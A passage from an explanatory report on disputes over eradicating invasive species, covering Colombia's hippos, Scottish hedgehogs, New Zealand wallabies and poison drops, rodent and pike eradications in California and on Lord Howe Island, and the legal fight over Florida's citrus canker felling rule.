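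An official count in 2022 found 169 hippos across about 43,000 km², though 114 still lived around Hacienda Nápoles. The hippos erode riverbanks, add organic matter to the water and compete with manatees and otters. The Humboldt Institute, a Colombian research body, recorded 15 direct attacks on people in 2022 and expects the herd to keep growing if nobody intervenes.

| Year | Hippos | Basis | Doubling time since the previous date |
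|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 4 | Escobar's purchase | – |
| 2022 | 169 | Official count | 7.6 years |
| 2030 | 500 | Projection | 5.1 years |
| 2035 | 1,000 | Projection | 5 years |

Most reports from 2026 give the current number as about 200, which does not fit these projections well. The herd would have grown by only 18 per cent in the four years since the count, and would need to grow by 150 per cent in the next four to reach 500. Steady growth from 169 to 500 would give about 290 hippos in 2026, so either the figure of 200 is too low or the projections are too high. La República's *Colombia pone en marcha un plan para aplicar la eutanasia* (2026) gives 260, which is closer to the projected path.

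Sterilisation has not kept up with breeding. Vets have operated on more than 30 hippos since 2010, or about two a year, while a herd of 200 growing at the projected rate adds nearly 30 a year. At about $9,800 per operation, sterilising 260 hippos would cost about $2.5 million. A government might be able to afford that, but the practical difficulties may matter more. Jorge Moreno Bernal, a researcher in Barranquilla, told Scientific American that each operation needs cranes and endangers people. Sterilised hippos also stay in the river. A 2023 study cited by the magazine estimated that sterilisation and relocation would cost at least $1 million to $2 million just to slow growth enough to make eradication feasible, and that hippos might still be there 50 to 100 years later.

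Relocation has depended on other countries taking the hippos. Mexico, India and the Philippines once said they were willing to take up to 85 between them, but the Colombian government now says no country has agreed to take any. Some refused because the whole herd descends from four animals, and inbreeding has already caused deformities.

Colombia declared the hippo an invasive species in 2022. In November 2023 the environment minister, Susana Muhamad, announced that the government would sterilise 20 hippos by the end of the year, send others abroad and cull some, as reported in Scientific American's *Invasive ‘Cocaine Hippos’ Are Being Sterilized in Colombia*. No cull followed. A judge had once protected the hippos from hunters, but in September 2024 the Administrative Court of Cundinamarca ordered the ministry to draw up rules within three months for eradicating the species. The ministry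 missed the deadline, according to bne IntelliNews' *Colombia to cull dozens of Escobar's hippos*.

Colombia approved a protocol for killing hippos on 13 April 2026, about 16 months late. Irene Vélez, the environment minister at the time, planned to kill about 80 animals in the second half of the year. The budget of 7.2 billion pesos (about $2 million) also covered confinement and relocation. Vélez argued that sterilisation and talks with other countries had failed, according to Mongabay's *Colombia announces plan to cull Pablo Escobar's feral hippos* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that activists called the plan murder and that scientists who supported it received death threats.

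Colombians elected a new president before the cull could begin. In July his choice for environment minister, Fabio Arjona, ruled out lethal control, even if experts recommended it, because of the signal it would send. He promised a sanctuary instead. By November his ministry was backing the killing of ten hippos in the department of Antioquia, according to Excélsior's *Hipopótamos de Pablo Escobar*. The authorities selected animals that were aggressive or lived close to people, including one near a school. That choice may have made the decision easier to defend, because opponents had to address the danger to children as well as the damage to a river.

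ABC Color's *Se inicia eutanasia de 10 hipopótamos de Pablo Escobar* (2026) dates the start of the killing to 18 November. That date may mark only the start of the programme, because two days later La República still described the captures and injections as future steps. On 2 December Radio Salta wrote that Colombia had begun killing the hippos, but did not say how many were dead.

It may not be too late to eradicate the hippos. If 260 animals increase by 14.5 per cent a year, as the projections imply, the authorities must remove about 38 a year to stop the growth. The 80 killings planned in April would have been enough to do this, but ten in five months would not be, since the herd would add about 16 in that time. Finding the last few animals in such a large river basin could take years. Even so, the refusal to kill hippos has probably held Colombia back more than a lack of means.

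### Hedgehogs on the Uists

Relocation was more practical on the Uists, islands in Scotland's Outer Hebrides. Somebody released a few hedgehogs on South Uist in 1974, and their descendants spread north and ate the eggs of ground-nesting wading birds. In 2003 Scottish Natural Heritage, the government's conservation agency, began killing the hedgehogs by lethal injection. It argued that hedgehogs moved to the mainland would suffer more.

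Rescue groups paid islanders for live hedgehogs and took them to the mainland. Researchers tracked some of the relocated animals and found that healthy ones could survive the move. In 2007 the agency stopped the cull and switched to relocating the hedgehogs.

The campaigners' alternative, relocation, was one that managers could use. Hedgehogs are small and native to the nearby mainland, and they have to be caught whether they are killed or moved. Only the last point is true of hippos in Colombia. But relocation did not eradicate the hedgehogs quickly either, and they were still living on the islands more than ten years later. The delay does not fully explain this, because hedgehogs were already widespread when the cull began.

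### Illegal releases of wallabies in New Zealand

While opponents on the Uists took animals away, some people in New Zealand catch wallabies and release them in new places. Wallabies are Australian marsupials that damage New Zealand's forests and farmland. The national eradication programme first aims to confine them to designated containment areas and remove the populations outside. Eradication requires that no animals come in from elsewhere, and illegal releases break this basic condition.

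For *The Illegal Catch-and-Release of Wallabies*, Kaine and Wright (2025) surveyed 1,000 New Zealanders online in July 2023. They asked for people's opinions of catching and releasing wallabies, not whether they had done it, since few would admit to a crime. About 6 per cent strongly agreed that it was the right thing to do, and about 38 per cent strongly agreed that it was bad.

Supporters of releasing wallabies tended to believe that the animals bring economic benefits and that hunting controls them as well as poison does. Those who hunted were more likely to want wallabies to be more widespread, to make hunting easier. So love of animals was not the main motive, although some people interviewed before the survey thought that animal rescuers might also release wallabies. Hunters as a group did not favour releases more than other people did.

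We cannot tell from the survey how many people release wallabies. Some of the 6 per cent may have answered carelessly, and the sample was older, richer and better educated than the population. Six per cent of New Zealand's roughly four million adults would be about 240,000 people, and even one supporter with a vehicle could start a new population. Fines are unlikely to deter many of them, because hunting takes place in remote areas with few witnesses. Persuasion may not work well either, because Kaine and Wright found that supporters of releases cared about the subject as much as opponents did, and people with strong views seldom change them. The best defence may be the majority, who were fairly willing to report wallabies outside the containment areas.

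Someone who releases wallabies can undo years of other people's work without anyone's agreement, whereas opponents who sue or protest usually have to persuade a judge or a minister.

### The ethical argument over killing

The animal-rights argument against killing can be set out in three premises: each animal has a claim not to be killed, being non-native does not cancel that claim, and harm to a species is not harm to an individual. If all three are true, an authority may not kill grey squirrels merely to save the red squirrel as a species.

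According to *Environmental wrongs and animal rights*, hardly any animal rights advocate disputes that animals have a right to a full natural life, except in extreme cases such as self-protection. Conservationists can reply that native animals are individuals too. Where grey squirrels move in, more young red squirrels die in their first year, so leaving the grey squirrels alone also leads to deaths. A defender of animal rights might answer that a grey squirrel violates no rights by eating a red squirrel's food, but a trapper violates the grey squirrel's rights by killing it. This answer is weaker for invasive species than for natural competition, because people caused the competition by introducing the animals.

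Markarian and Lovvorn (2004), in *Swan Song?*, argue that people should not blame a species that they themselves introduced. Most conservationists could agree, since they want to remove invasive animals because of the harm they do, not to punish them. The dispute is then about how much harm the animals do. Cucuzzella (2004), in *The Mute Swan Case, the Fund for Animals, et al. v. Norton*, insists that mute swans are unquestionably harmful. But a Maryland official had described their effect on the bay as a whole as negligible at current numbers, though the local damage could be serious.

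The disagreement over species is harder to settle. On the animal rights view, the loss of a species injures no one, because a species feels nothing. Conservationists answer that a species has value beyond that of its living members, and that extinction is permanent. E Magazine's *The Greenie Wars* quotes Michael Hutchins, who led the Wildlife Society, an American professional body, as concluding that "animal rights and conservation are incompatible at the most fundamental level".

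Conservationists can also reply that if the authorities will eventually kill the animals anyway, delay means killing more of them. This argument does not depend on the value of species. At its average growth rate, Colombia's whole hippo herd would have numbered about 50 in 2009, when the outcry over Pepe began. The government's April 2026 plan was to kill about 80. The swans are weaker evidence, because Maryland's 2005 plan to kill up to 1,000 exceeded the 525 that Sullivan had saved but not the 1,500 in the original permit.

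This reply should trouble anyone who wants as little death and suffering as possible. It has less force against someone who believes animals have rights, because killing an animal today would still violate its rights even if its death spared others later. The reply also assumes that a later cull is inevitable. Opponents may hope for a permanent end to killing, and in Piedmont, where the authorities now aim only at control, most of the grey squirrels will never be trapped. That outcome harms red squirrels, which the argument about numbers doesn't take into account.

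*Environmental wrongs and animal rights* adds that activists have hardly protested against the killing of brown tree snakes on Guam or cane toads in Australia. Squirrels, swans and hippos have many more defenders than snakes. Campaigns seem to depend more on an animal's appeal than on the principle of animal rights. This helps managers predict which removals will meet resistance, though it does not refute the principle.

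Activists in Colombia told DW that solving the hippo problem by killing sets a poor example for a country that has been through decades of armed conflict. Environmental History Now's *Whim, Negligence, and Socio-Ecological Harm* (2026) calls the decision to kill at least 80 hippos "an administrative and ethical failure". One can agree and still support the cull, since the failure may have been not acting in the decades when a smaller intervention would have been enough.

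### Proposals for cooperation

Perry and Perry think managers and animal rights groups can work together without settling their philosophical dispute. They advise managers to consult social scientists and ethicists before choosing a method. They ask animal rights groups to give more support to alternatives to killing, which managers often reject as too expensive. They also recommend that both sides work together to keep new species from arriving, since prevention protects native wildlife without killing anything.

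A programme against feral pigs in Fort Worth, Texas, is cited as a success. The pigs had damaged habitat at a nature centre inside the city limits, where the law generally forbids firearms. Passport to Texas' *Feral Hogs* (2007) describes how the staff worked with various groups to find a method that was safe in a city and humane enough for animal welfare supporters to accept. The aim was to control the pigs rather than eradicate them, so the programme is limited evidence about eradication.

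Consulting opponents does not always prevent conflict. The Italian officials changed their method after talking to animal rights groups and still faced charges. Talks are more likely to help if opponents want to reduce the animals' suffering than if they reject all killing, and managers can find out which before trapping starts.

Sharing the cost of alternatives is a stronger test of opponents' good faith, because they have to support a method that might work. The rescue groups on the Uists did this with their own money and volunteers. In Colombia, the regional environmental authority, Cornare, plans to keep sterilising some hippos while others are killed, and the government is seeking donations to reduce the cost.

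## Disputes over poisons

Many people who accept that rats or pike must be killed still object to the poison, because it may also reach their drinking water or the native animals that managers want to protect. Such objections delayed removals for years on the Farallon Islands and at Lake Davis in California, and on Lord Howe Island in Australia. All three populations were confined, so the delays mattered less than they did for the grey squirrel in Italy. Objectors also won changes in how managers applied the poison, and these may have mattered more than the delays.

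### How the main poisons work

Eradication requires putting every animal that can breed at risk of being killed, and over a large area poison is often the only affordable way to do this. Two helicopters baited 85 per cent of Lord Howe Island in 76 flying hours, according to the Lord Howe Island Board's *Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication Project* (2025). In the island's small settlement, where staff mostly put the bait in boxes, the work took about 60 people more than five months. *The LAST Mile* (Birand, Hay and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of nearly 88 per cent for mammal eradications on islands over the past century. Most of those islands were small and uninhabited, and the rodent eradications relied heavily on poison.

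Brodifacoum, a poison commonly used against rats and mice, stops blood from clotting, so animals that eat it bleed internally. Both sides in *Brook Valley Community Group Inc v The Brook Waimarama Sanctuary Trust* (2018), a case in the Court of Appeal of New Zealand, accepted that rodents usually die seven to ten days after a lethal dose. The delay helps managers, because a rat that fell ill at once would stop eating the bait. But it also prolongs the animal's suffering and gives predators days to catch a poisoned rat.

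The bait contains only about 20 milligrams of brodifacoum per kilogram, so the 47 tonnes that the helicopters spread on Lord Howe held less than one kilogram of the poison. But brodifacoum builds up in the body and takes weeks to months to break down, so a bird can die from eating either the bait or poisoned rodents. The Australian Department of Agriculture records that after a rat eradication on Palmyra Atoll in the Pacific, people found six bristle-thighed curlews dead with brodifacoum in their bodies, about 7 per cent of the number counted beforehand. They also found two dead ruddy turnstones, about 10 per cent of those counted. More birds may have died, since searchers seldom find every carcass.

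Sodium fluoroacetate, known as 1080, blocks the process by which cells get energy from food. New Zealand's agencies drop it from aircraft to control possums, rats and stoats over large forests. In 2011 the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, an independent watchdog, assessed the poison's effectiveness, safety and humaneness. She concluded that 1080 "scores surprisingly well", though it was not perfect, and that nothing else was practical and affordable in large, inaccessible areas. She considered another poison, brodifacoum, much more dangerous to non-target wildlife because it lasts so long.

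Rotenone, which comes from the roots of certain plants, prevents cells from using oxygen. Fish absorb it through their gills and suffocate even in water with plenty of oxygen. It kills trout as readily as pike, so managers have to restock a lake afterwards. At Lake Davis in 1997, the rotenone concentration fell by half within five days and was too low to detect after 48 days. A chemical added to the liquid product to strengthen the poison lasted about seven months.

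Because of these risks, a plan to use poison usually needs an environmental assessment, a product permit and talks with residents, and sometimes faces a court review. People who might drink or breathe a chemical also object because they fear for their own health, as Californians did when planes sprayed towns against the light brown apple moth.

### Mice on the Farallon Islands

The South Farallon Islands are 49 hectares of rock, 27 miles from San Francisco. McChesney (2020), in *Invasive House Mouse Eradication Project*, reports 300,000 breeding seabirds there, the largest colony in the contiguous United States. Invasive house mice do much of their harm indirectly, by attracting burrowing owls that also eat ashy storm-petrels, a small seabird. Opponents of poisoning the mice have suggested moving the owls instead. That would be a smaller intervention, but managers would have to repeat it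 for as long as the mice attracted new owls.

In 2009, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, which runs the refuge, included eradicating the mice in a 15-year plan. It completed its environmental impact statement ten years later and expected to make a final decision in June 2019. It asked the California Coastal Commission to agree that the project was consistent with state coastal law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to dump rat poison on Farallon Islands questioned* (2019), the Service said it had examined 49 methods, including trapping and fertility control, before choosing brodifacoum, and the commission's staff supported the plan.

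At the hearing on 10 July 2019, the commission's chair, Dayna Bochco, said, "We haven't been convinced this is the best and only way to go." Several other commissioners seemed ready to vote against the plan, and the Service withdrew its request (Newberry and Xia, 2019). The commissioners wanted to know how the Service would protect other species from more than a tonne of bait. Point Blue, a research group that works on the islands and supports the eradication, objected in its *Farallon Islands Restoration Update* (2019) that agencies usually settle some of those details later, in an operational plan. Waiting avoids wasted work if a plan is rejected, but here it left the Service unable to satisfy the commissioners, whose agreement it needed.

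The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service made a new request in 2021. The commission agreed to it with conditions on 16 December, by five votes to three, according to WildCare's *Stop the Farallon Islands Poison Drop* (2021), written by opponents of the plan. The Service confirms the conditional agreement but dates it to July 2022. The Service still had to make its own final decision and does not appear to have published one.

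The project is better described as stalled than abandoned. The claim that the Service abandoned it in 2024 comes from an opponent's blog, and the Service seems to have made no such announcement. Million Trees' *A Reprieve for Wildlife on the Farallon Islands* reported that the plan was off "for the moment" because budget cuts had left no money for it, and warned that private funding could revive it.

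The blogger did not claim that opponents had stopped the project. But the years of assessment and review had probably made it harder to pay for, because funding for the national refuge system had fallen from $765 million in 2010 to $527 million in 2023.

### Rats and mice on Lord Howe Island

Lord Howe Island lies 600 km east of Australia and covers 1,455 hectares. Mice arrived in about the 1860s, and rats came ashore from a stranded ship in 1918. The rats probably wiped out five bird species found nowhere else (Harper, Pahor and Birch 2020, *The Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication*). Eradication was first suggested in 2001. The state and federal governments provided A$9.5 million in 2012, which led some residents to think the decision had already been made and further consultation was pointless.

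About 350 people live on the island permanently. They lease their land from the Lord Howe Island Board, which is also the local government and ran the eradication. Many opponents distrusted the Board more than they feared the poison. Residents voted on the plan in 2015, and the Board describes the result as divided. The Board says the project was approved in 2017, while Harper and colleagues date the final decision to September 2018. In February 2018, the managers postponed the baiting to 2019 because the national pesticide regulator had not yet issued its licence and they could not plan without knowing its conditions, according to the Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication Project's *Lessons Learned* page.

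The managers had planned to scatter some of the bait by hand in the settlement. Opponents preferred closed bait stations, and the Board agreed to use only these in the built-up area. Mice travel so little that staff had to place stations every ten metres, with nearly 19,000 outdoors and about 3,500 inside buildings. Opponents brought two legal challenges, which failed but took up managers' time and delayed the work. A few leaseholders refused to let staff in until June 2019, when officials warned them of the penalties under the state's Biosecurity Act. The Italian squirrel trappers had no comparable power to enter private land.

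The managers expected most rats to be dead within six weeks, but from early July they found another 281, about 16 per cent of the estimated original number in the northern settlement. Many of these rats had avoided the stations but ate the same bait when staff scattered it on the ground. In the southern settlement, where staff had scattered bait close to most houses, they found only one live rat during the final searches.

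Harper and colleagues suspect that more than 30 years of careless poisoning had made some rats ill without killing them, which taught them to avoid the stations. A heavy crop of Norfolk pine seeds may also have kept rats alive. Either way, the compromise with opponents made it harder to kill the last few animals, the stage at which eradications most often fail. The compromise was not necessarily a mistake, because it also won support among residents, and the Board might never have gained access to opponents' land to scatter bait there.

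Dogs helped find the last rats of 2019, and the final one, found on 9 October, was pregnant. According to Mouse-Free Marion, people caught a male and another pregnant female in April 2021, a few months before the usual two-year waiting period ended. Dean, in *After 100 years, have rats finally been removed*, reports that teams with dogs then killed nearly 100 rats, and puts the cost of the original programme at $16 million. The Board now admits that it declared success too early.

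In July 2023 staff searched again with cameras, tracking tunnels, chew cards and dogs. Christensen (2023) reported that they found no rodents and that experts from New Zealand checked the analysis. The Board concludes that almost certainly none are left. Opposition delayed the eradication and made it more expensive, but did not prevent it.

### Pike in Lake Davis

Northern pike are large predatory fish that are not native to California. In 1991 the state's Department of Fish and Game used rotenone to remove them from Frenchman's Reservoir, two years after confirming they were there. In 1994 an angler caught a pike in Lake Davis, a 1,619-hectare reservoir in the same part of the Sierra Nevada. The department feared that pike would escape downstream and eat salmon, and planned the same treatment.

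Lake Davis supplied drinking water to the town of Portola. Residents objected especially to the liquid form of rotenone, which contained trichloroethylene, a chemical that can cause cancer. They forced the department to use less of the liquid but could not stop the project, according to Little in *Plumas lake poisoned despite civil disobedience*. The department overcame the last legal challenges in early October 1997. Hours before the treatment, on 15 October, town councillor Bill Powers and three others chained themselves to a buoy in the lake.

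Crews put about 29 tonnes of powder and 60,000 litres of liquid into the lake and its streams over two days, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Lake Davis, CA, Rotenone Application*. Within ten days the authorities had received 16 reports of illness. State toxicologists thought the poison was an unlikely cause, because the lowest dose of the liquid product that harmed animals in tests was more than a thousand times the level of rotenone in the air. Trichloroethylene was undetectable in the lake after five days. But rotenone escaped into the creek below the dam, partly because crews had added too little of the chemical that neutralises it, and the water board cited the department for a violation. Residents probably overestimated the cancer risk, but they had some reason to doubt the department's competence.

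In May 1999 somebody caught a pike in the lake again. It is not certain whether some fish had survived the treatment or somebody had released new ones, but UC Davis' *New Angle Needed to Get Pike Out of Lake Davis* reports DNA evidence that favours survival. If some did survive, one possible reason is that the poison was initially weakest in the deepest water. Nobody has shown that the reduction in liquid also contributed.

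The delay before 1997 is a less likely cause. The department took three years to treat Lake Davis, only one more than it had taken at Frenchman's Reservoir. The growth of the pike population in those years also did not make the task much bigger, because the amount of rotenone needed depends on the volume of water, not the number of fish.

After the failure, the department consulted the public and considered 40 alternatives. Its plan for 2000 had 12 measures, none of which used poison, according to Lee's *Northern Pike Control at Lake Davis, California*. Four years and $12 million after the treatment, the state had put eradication aside and was using nets, hooks and electric shocks to keep pike numbers down, High Country News reported.

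In January 2007 the state announced a second treatment, using a new liquid formula. According to the California Department of Fish and Game's *DFG Announces Project to Eradicate Northern Pike from Lake Davis* (2007), this followed nearly eight years of work with the community. Powers, by then a county supervisor, had become much friendlier to the idea. "Most of the former opposition was because they were shoving something down our throats," he told the Los Angeles Times (*New plan to eradicate pike from Lake Davis gets friendlier reception*).

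In September 2007 crews added about 16,000 gallons (60,000 litres) of the new product to the lake, this time after lowering the water level. They collected nearly 50,000 pounds of dead fish, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State finishes its cleanup of fish poisoned*, and the lake reopened in January. The Fisheries Blog's *Eliminating an Invasive Predator* (2012) reports that later samples contained a few catfish and no pike. The second attempt appears to have succeeded, ten years after the first and with much less resistance.

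### New Zealand's exemption and the Brook sanctuary

New Zealand's government tried to shorten such disputes by changing the law. Under the Resource Management Act, anyone dropping poison where it might enter water generally needed either a rule in the local plan that allowed it or a separate consent. Some councils allowed a drop with a few conditions, while others required a full application for the same work. Officials counted more than 200 consents for aerial 1080 operations in ten years and estimated that compliance cost NZ$10.7 million, which could have paid for treating another 63,000 hectares a year.

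One council's consent limited the number of 1080 drops, which made it hard to respond in years when trees produce a lot of seed and rodents multiply. A delay of months can matter a great deal in those years.

The Parliamentary Commissioner recommended simpler rules in June 2011, but the exemption did not take effect until 1 April 2017. It covers 1080, brodifacoum and rotenone. For brodifacoum, it applies only inside predator-proof fences and on islands other than the two main ones. Operators must notify the regional council at least 48 hours before a drop and report on it afterwards. National rules on hazardous substances still apply. The Ministry for the Environment's *Streamlining the use of three vertebrate toxic agents* page lists the exemption as in force.

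Opponents challenged the exemption almost immediately. The Brook Waimarama Sanctuary is a fenced forest of about 700 hectares near Nelson. The trust that runs it had applied in 2015 for permission to drop brodifacoum on its rats and mice. The trust received consent in May 2016, with 47 conditions, but postponed the drops to 2017. The fence also contributed to the delay, because the trust did not finish it until September 2016. When the exemption took effect, the trust gave up the part of its consent that covered aerial drops, and the council cancelled 44 of the conditions.

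The Brook Valley Community Group, a local society, argued in court that the minister had used the exemption to exclude the public from decisions about particular places, and that the trust still needed a separate consent because bait would land on streambeds. The minister replied that the group opposed these poisons altogether and had asked for at least 12 months' notice of any operation, according to Scoop's *Legal challenge to pest control regulations disappointing*.

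The High Court rejected the challenge. On 31 August 2017 the Court of Appeal refused to stop the drops while the group appealed, and the trust began them two days later, as RMLA's *Controversial 1080 drop commences over Nelson sanctuary* (2017) reported. The trust finished the last of three drops on 18 October. The Court of Appeal did not dismiss the full appeal until December 2018. It held that protecting native species was consistent with the purpose of the Act and that nobody needed two consents for the same discharge.

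In May 2019 the Supreme Court of New Zealand refused to hear a further appeal in *Brook Valley Community Group Incorporated v Brook Waimarama Sanctuary Trust* (2019), partly because the trust had already dropped the bait and planned no more, so a ruling would have little practical effect. In Maryland, Judge Sullivan had kept the swans alive so that a win for their defenders could still save them. In New Zealand, the High Court had already found the drops lawful, and the judges let them go ahead before the appeals were over, although the poison could not be taken back if the group later won.

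The exemption did not save the Brook trust much time, because the trust already had its consent. It removed most of the conditions but gave opponents a new national rule to challenge. It mainly benefits later operators, who can avoid the local process and rely on a rule that the courts have upheld. Neighbours, however, lose the chance to ask for conditions suited to their own streams and land.

### Whether delay closes the window on an island

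Once rats have filled an island, waiting makes eradication little harder, so managers can often try again after a failure. A 2012 attempt on Wake Atoll in the Pacific left some rats alive, and the organisation Island Conservation reported success there in April 2026, according to *Eradication*, a Million Trees blog post that casts doubt on such claims.

Delays still harm native species. The New Daily (2021) reported that the number of woodhens, flightless birds found only on Lord Howe, doubled in the 12 months after the baiting. Managers had kept many of them in captivity during the operation to protect them from the poison. If the baiting had happened earlier, the woodhens might have recovered years sooner. If a species dies out during a dispute, even a completely successful eradication comes too late for it. Sullivan thought Maryland could wait partly because its swans were increasing slowly.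 Judging urgency by population growth would miss most of the harm on an island, where the rats do not increase at all.

Delay also prolongs routine poisoning. Before the eradication, Lord Howe's settlement received about 4.5 tonnes of bait a year. The eradication used about 59 tonnes, as much as the settlement received in 13 years, and took place 18 years after it was first suggested. The comparison is rough because the poisons differed, but people who want less poison on an island have a reason to support one large operation. Continued baiting may also have made the rats harder to kill. If Harper and colleagues are right that the rats learned to avoid the bait stations, more than half of the period in which they did so came after 2001.

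A reservoir is less secure than a remote island, because a single escape can suddenly end a chance of eradication that has lasted for years. If pike had, to take an invented figure, a 5 per cent chance each year of escaping from Lake Davis and establishing themselves downstream, the chance of at least one such escape over *n* years would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 34 per cent for the eight years from 1999 to 2007. This calculation shows why the department kept trying to hold down the number of pike during its talks with residents.

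### Genetic methods

Opponents of poison often hope a better method will replace it. The California Coastal Commission (2021) listed research on gene drives among its documents on the Farallon plan. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population even if it reduces breeding. In theory, one release of altered mice could eliminate all the mice on an island. Birand and colleagues caution that even a fairly effective drive could take ten years or more to remove about 200,000 mice, and that the drives tested in mammals so far have worked poorly.

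They therefore simulated three methods in which the alteration dies out unless managers keep releasing altered males. In one, the males' daughters die, and in another the daughters are sterile. The third, called Gravid Lethal, exists only as an idea. It would make embryos produce a toxin that kills their mother.

The simulated island covered 125 hectares and had about 11,000 mice. Poison first killed more than 90 per cent of them, and managers then released altered males to try to eliminate the survivors. Low-effort releases usually failed. Releasing males at 64 sites across the island worked best. When managers used Gravid Lethal and released males only where monitoring had detected unaltered mice, successful eradications took a little over two years and needed about 400 to 700 altered males. Without monitoring, managers released 7,680 or more. Targeted releases depend on recognising unaltered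 mice from traces of DNA in the environment, a technique in early development.

Birand and colleagues conclude that these methods could supplement poison but are unlikely to replace it. They might let managers use less poison or avoid a second drop, which would help address objections about residues and the deaths of other species.

But genetic methods would also raise new objections. Residents would have to accept the release of genetically modified animals, possibly more in total than the island had to begin with. A gene drive could spread to places where nobody wants to eradicate the species, so it would face stricter regulation than methods that die out. And people who object to killing would have little reason to prefer Gravid Lethal, which kills pregnant females.

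Nobody knows when a genetic method will be ready. Mice on the Farallons have nowhere to spread in the meantime, but the owls would go on eating storm-petrels. In the simulations, managers also had to spread poison before they released any mice, so the commissioners would still have had to decide about the brodifacoum.

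## Landowners and prosecutors against the felling of infected trees

An eradication can end up in court even when nobody wants to protect the invader. Landowners fought campaigns against two bacterial tree diseases, citrus canker in Florida and *Xylella fastidiosa* infection in Apulia, the heel of Italy, because the authorities wanted to fell healthy trees around each infected one. The authorities justified this with estimates of how far the bacteria could have spread, so opponents challenged the science as well as the felling.

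### The 1,900-foot rule

Citrus canker blemishes fruit and makes leaves and fruit drop early, although the fruit remains edible. Wind-driven rain carries the bacteria from tree to tree, and people spread them on tools and plants. Florida's growers also feared a quarantine that would keep their fresh fruit out of other states and countries. The state had declared canker eradicated in 1933 and again in 1994, but in 1995 inspectors found it near Miami International Airport. The second declaration was probably premature. According to the National Research Council's *Strategic Planning for the Florida Citrus Industry* (2010), bacteria found later in west central Florida were genetically identical to those of an outbreak in the 1980s.

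At first the state's agriculture department removed or cut back all citrus trees within 125 feet (38 metres) of an infected one, a distance taken from a study in Argentina. This did not stop the disease. According to EPPO, the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, the infested area in Miami grew from 33 to 230 km² within 17 months. It was doubling about every six months, and no court had yet intervened.

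Inspectors were always late, because symptoms are easiest to see about 107 days after the rainstorm that spreads the bacteria. To be useful, the felling had to cover the distance the bacteria travelled in the meantime. Tim Gottwald, a plant pathologist at the U.S. Department of Agriculture, set out to measure that distance. *Geo-referenced spatiotemporal analysis of the urban citrus canker epidemic in Florida* (2002) describes how researchers mapped 18,769 trees in five areas of Miami, estimated when each diseased tree had caught canker, and measured how far it stood from the nearest tree that already had it. The maximum distances ranged from 12 to 3,474 metres, depending on the area and the month. These are minimum estimates, because some trees must have caught canker from a source further away than the nearest one.

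The old 125-foot radius had covered only 30 to 41 per cent of new infections. About twenty people, including scientists, met in Orlando to discuss the results and chose a radius of 1,900 feet (579 metres), which would cover 95 per cent. The choice of 95 per cent was therefore a judgement about how many infections the state could accept missing, and a different group might have chosen 90 or 99 per cent. A task force of regulators, scientists and growers unanimously recommended the new radius in March 1999.

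A circle with a radius of 1,900 feet covers 105 hectares, 231 times the area of the old one. In Bradenton, on the Gulf coast, inspectors found two infected trees in October 2001. Crews then destroyed 1,076 trees on 411 properties, according to the Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services' *Comprehensive Report on Citrus Canker in Florida* (2012). Hundreds of households lost healthy trees because of two infected ones, which helps explain the opposition to the rule.

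### Injunctions and search warrants

Homeowners first went to court over the 125-foot rule. They wanted evidence that a tree without symptoms could spread the disease. In early 1998 a judge stopped the felling, and the state suspended the removal of "exposed" trees, which looked healthy but stood near an infected one. Canker spread to new sites during the 12-month suspension, but the state also used that time to replace a rule that was not working.

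Lawsuits against the state's 1,900-foot rule began in 2000. The plaintiffs later included homeowners, a fruit company, several cities, and Broward and Miami-Dade counties. In November 2000 a Broward County judge barred the department from felling exposed trees, partly because it had not followed the proper procedure for making rules. After an appeal court reversed this decision, the legislature wrote the distance into the Citrus Canker Law of 2002. The same judge then ruled that the law was unconstitutional and the science behind it unsound.

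| Period | Restriction | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, about a year | No felling of exposed trees | The state developed the 1,900-foot rule |
| From November 2000 | No felling of exposed trees under the new rule | An appeal court reversed the order in 2001 because the plaintiffs should have sought an administrative review first |
| From May 2002 | Law held unconstitutional; no entry without a warrant | An appeal court upheld the felling rule in January 2003 |
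| August 2003 to February 2004 | No felling of exposed trees in three south-eastern counties | An appeal court overturned the injunction |

Between November 2000 and February 2004, court orders restricted the programme for at most about 32 of the 39 months. The figure may be lower, because the 2001 reversal could have left a gap before the next order. The department could still fell trees with visible symptoms, but the new rule was meant to reach the exposed trees that had caught canker and did not show it yet.

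The department also had to get into people's gardens. The legislature had allowed a single search warrant to cover a whole county, but the U.S. Constitution requires a warrant to name the particular place and give reasons for searching it. In *Florida Dept. of Agriculture and Consumer Services v. Haire* (2003), the Florida District Court of Appeal struck down county-wide warrants. It also considered an application to search 7,402 properties in one township, where the department had already inspected 2,350 properties and found infected trees on 47, or 2 per cent. A local judge had agreed to warrants only if the department destroyed no trees except infected ones. The judge also wanted a separate application for each property and refused to let the department add the signature electronically.

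The appeal judges allowed electronic signatures and let one application list many addresses. This protected owners against a blanket search without requiring a judge to sign 7,402 pieces of paper. The department also began sending staff door to door to ask for permission before it applied for a warrant. The Broward judge's ruling against county-wide warrants survived the appeal, although the Florida House of Representatives' *House of Representatives Staff Analysis* (2006) says that the appeal court overturned all his orders.

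### The Haire decision and the price of a healthy tree

On 12 February 2004, the Supreme Court of Florida upheld the Citrus Canker Law in *Haire v. Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*. The ruling depended largely on compensation. Under Florida law, if the state destroys property without paying for it, it must show that the threat is imminent and that it is destroying no more than necessary. If the state pays, the law authorizing the destruction only has to be reasonably connected to a legitimate purpose. Compensation therefore makes felling easier to defend in court, as well as fairer to the owner.

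The owners argued that the payment was only a token. The law set $100 per tree, reduced to $55 for 2003–04, and many owners received a gift card for a garden plant instead of cash for their first tree. The justices treated these sums as a minimum and ruled that owners could ask a court for the full value. Because owners had this option, the justices applied the easier test and found that the law met it.

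Florida's judges also accepted that the state could fell a tree without a prior hearing. An owner had ten days to ask an appeal court for a stay, and the court would consider only whether the tree stood within 1,900 feet of an infected one. Decades earlier, the same court had required a hearing before the state destroyed trees because of spreading decline, a disease caused by a tiny worm that travels underground at about 36 feet a year. Canker can travel much further in a single storm, so the judges made the owner's right to a prior hearing depend on how fast the disease spreads, much as Judge Sullivan had considered how slowly Maryland's swan population was growing.

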